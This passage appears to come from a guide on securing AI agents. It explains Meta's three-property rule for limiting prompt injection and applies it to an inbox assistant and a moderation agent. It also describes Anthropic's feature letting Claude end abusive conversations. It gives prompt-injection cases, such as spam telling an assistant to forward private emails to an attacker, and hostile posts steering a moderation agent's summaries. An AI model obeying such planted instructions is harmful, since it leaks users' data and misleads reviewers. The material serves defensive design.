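- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

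Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should not act autonomously and needs at least a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta describes an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message could contain instructions to forward private emails to an attacker. The developer can let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, deny it access to the real inbox, or have a person approve each reply to an unfamiliar address. Each option blocks the theft but makes the assistant less useful.

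High Touch Support had all three properties. It took requests from strangers, had access to account systems, and sent links that changed who controlled an account. The rule would still have allowed it, because comparing email addresses counted as validation. Meta evidently expected that check to be reliable, so following the rule without testing the check would not have prevented the incident. Somebody had to test it, for example by requesting a link to an unregistered address and confirming that none arrived.

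#### Applying the rule to a moderation agent

A moderation agent also tends to have all three properties. It has to read posts by people who may be hostile, it often needs an account's history or private reports, and its purpose is to change something. The table shows what happens if the operator removes each property.

| Property removed | How the agent works | What the operator gives up | What a hostile post can still do |
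|---|---|---|---|
| A, untrusted input | It receives only codes from a fixed list, such as "threat, second report", and never the post | The model's ability to judge context, which is the main reason for using one | Mislead whatever detector produced the code |
| B, sensitive access | It sees one public post and can only label or hide that post | The account's history, private reports and any power over accounts | Cause one post to be wrongly hidden or spared |
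| C, changing things | It reads the post and the history, and proposes an action from a fixed list | Speed, since a person or a separate service has to act | Tilt the proposal |

For closing accounts, it makes the most sense to remove C, the agent's ability to make changes itself. The agent keeps the context it needs, and a reviewer decides. The reviewer should see the original post as well as the agent's summary, because hostile text may have shaped the summary. Meta warns that people can blindly confirm what an agent proposes, the same automation bias that weakens human review of classifiers.

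An agent that sees only the public post, not the account's history, is suited to labeling and hiding posts, where waiting for a person would do more harm than most mistakes do. If a case looks serious, the platform can open a new session that can read the account's history but can only propose an action. The first session should pass on a case number and a category code, not its notes, because the notes could carry instructions planted in the post into the second session.

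The rule considers only how many of the properties an agent has, so it treats adding a warning label the same as deleting an account. Meta says the rule aims to prevent only the highest-impact results of prompt injection, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. The rule also does not cover ordinary mistakes, such as an agent misunderstanding trusted text and closing the wrong account.

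### Claude's power to end a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps. Anthropic described the feature as an experiment and developed it mainly as part of its research into whether AI systems might have welfare that matters. It is also a good example of a deliberately narrow power, because the model acts alone on text written by the user affected.

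According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, Claude should end persistently harmful or abusive conversations only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. Claude may also end a chat when the user asks it to. Anthropic directs it not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

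According to the announcement, the effect on the user is also limited. They can no longer send messages in that conversation, but they can start a new one immediately, and their other conversations are unaffected. They can also edit an earlier message in the ended chat and continue from there, so they do not lose a long piece of work.

The limits on what the user loses are stronger than the conditions on when to end a chat, because they do not depend on the model's judgement. The conditions are instructions, which the model can misapply. It might misread a desperate message as abuse and end a conversation with someone in danger, but that person could immediately open another chat and ask for help again.
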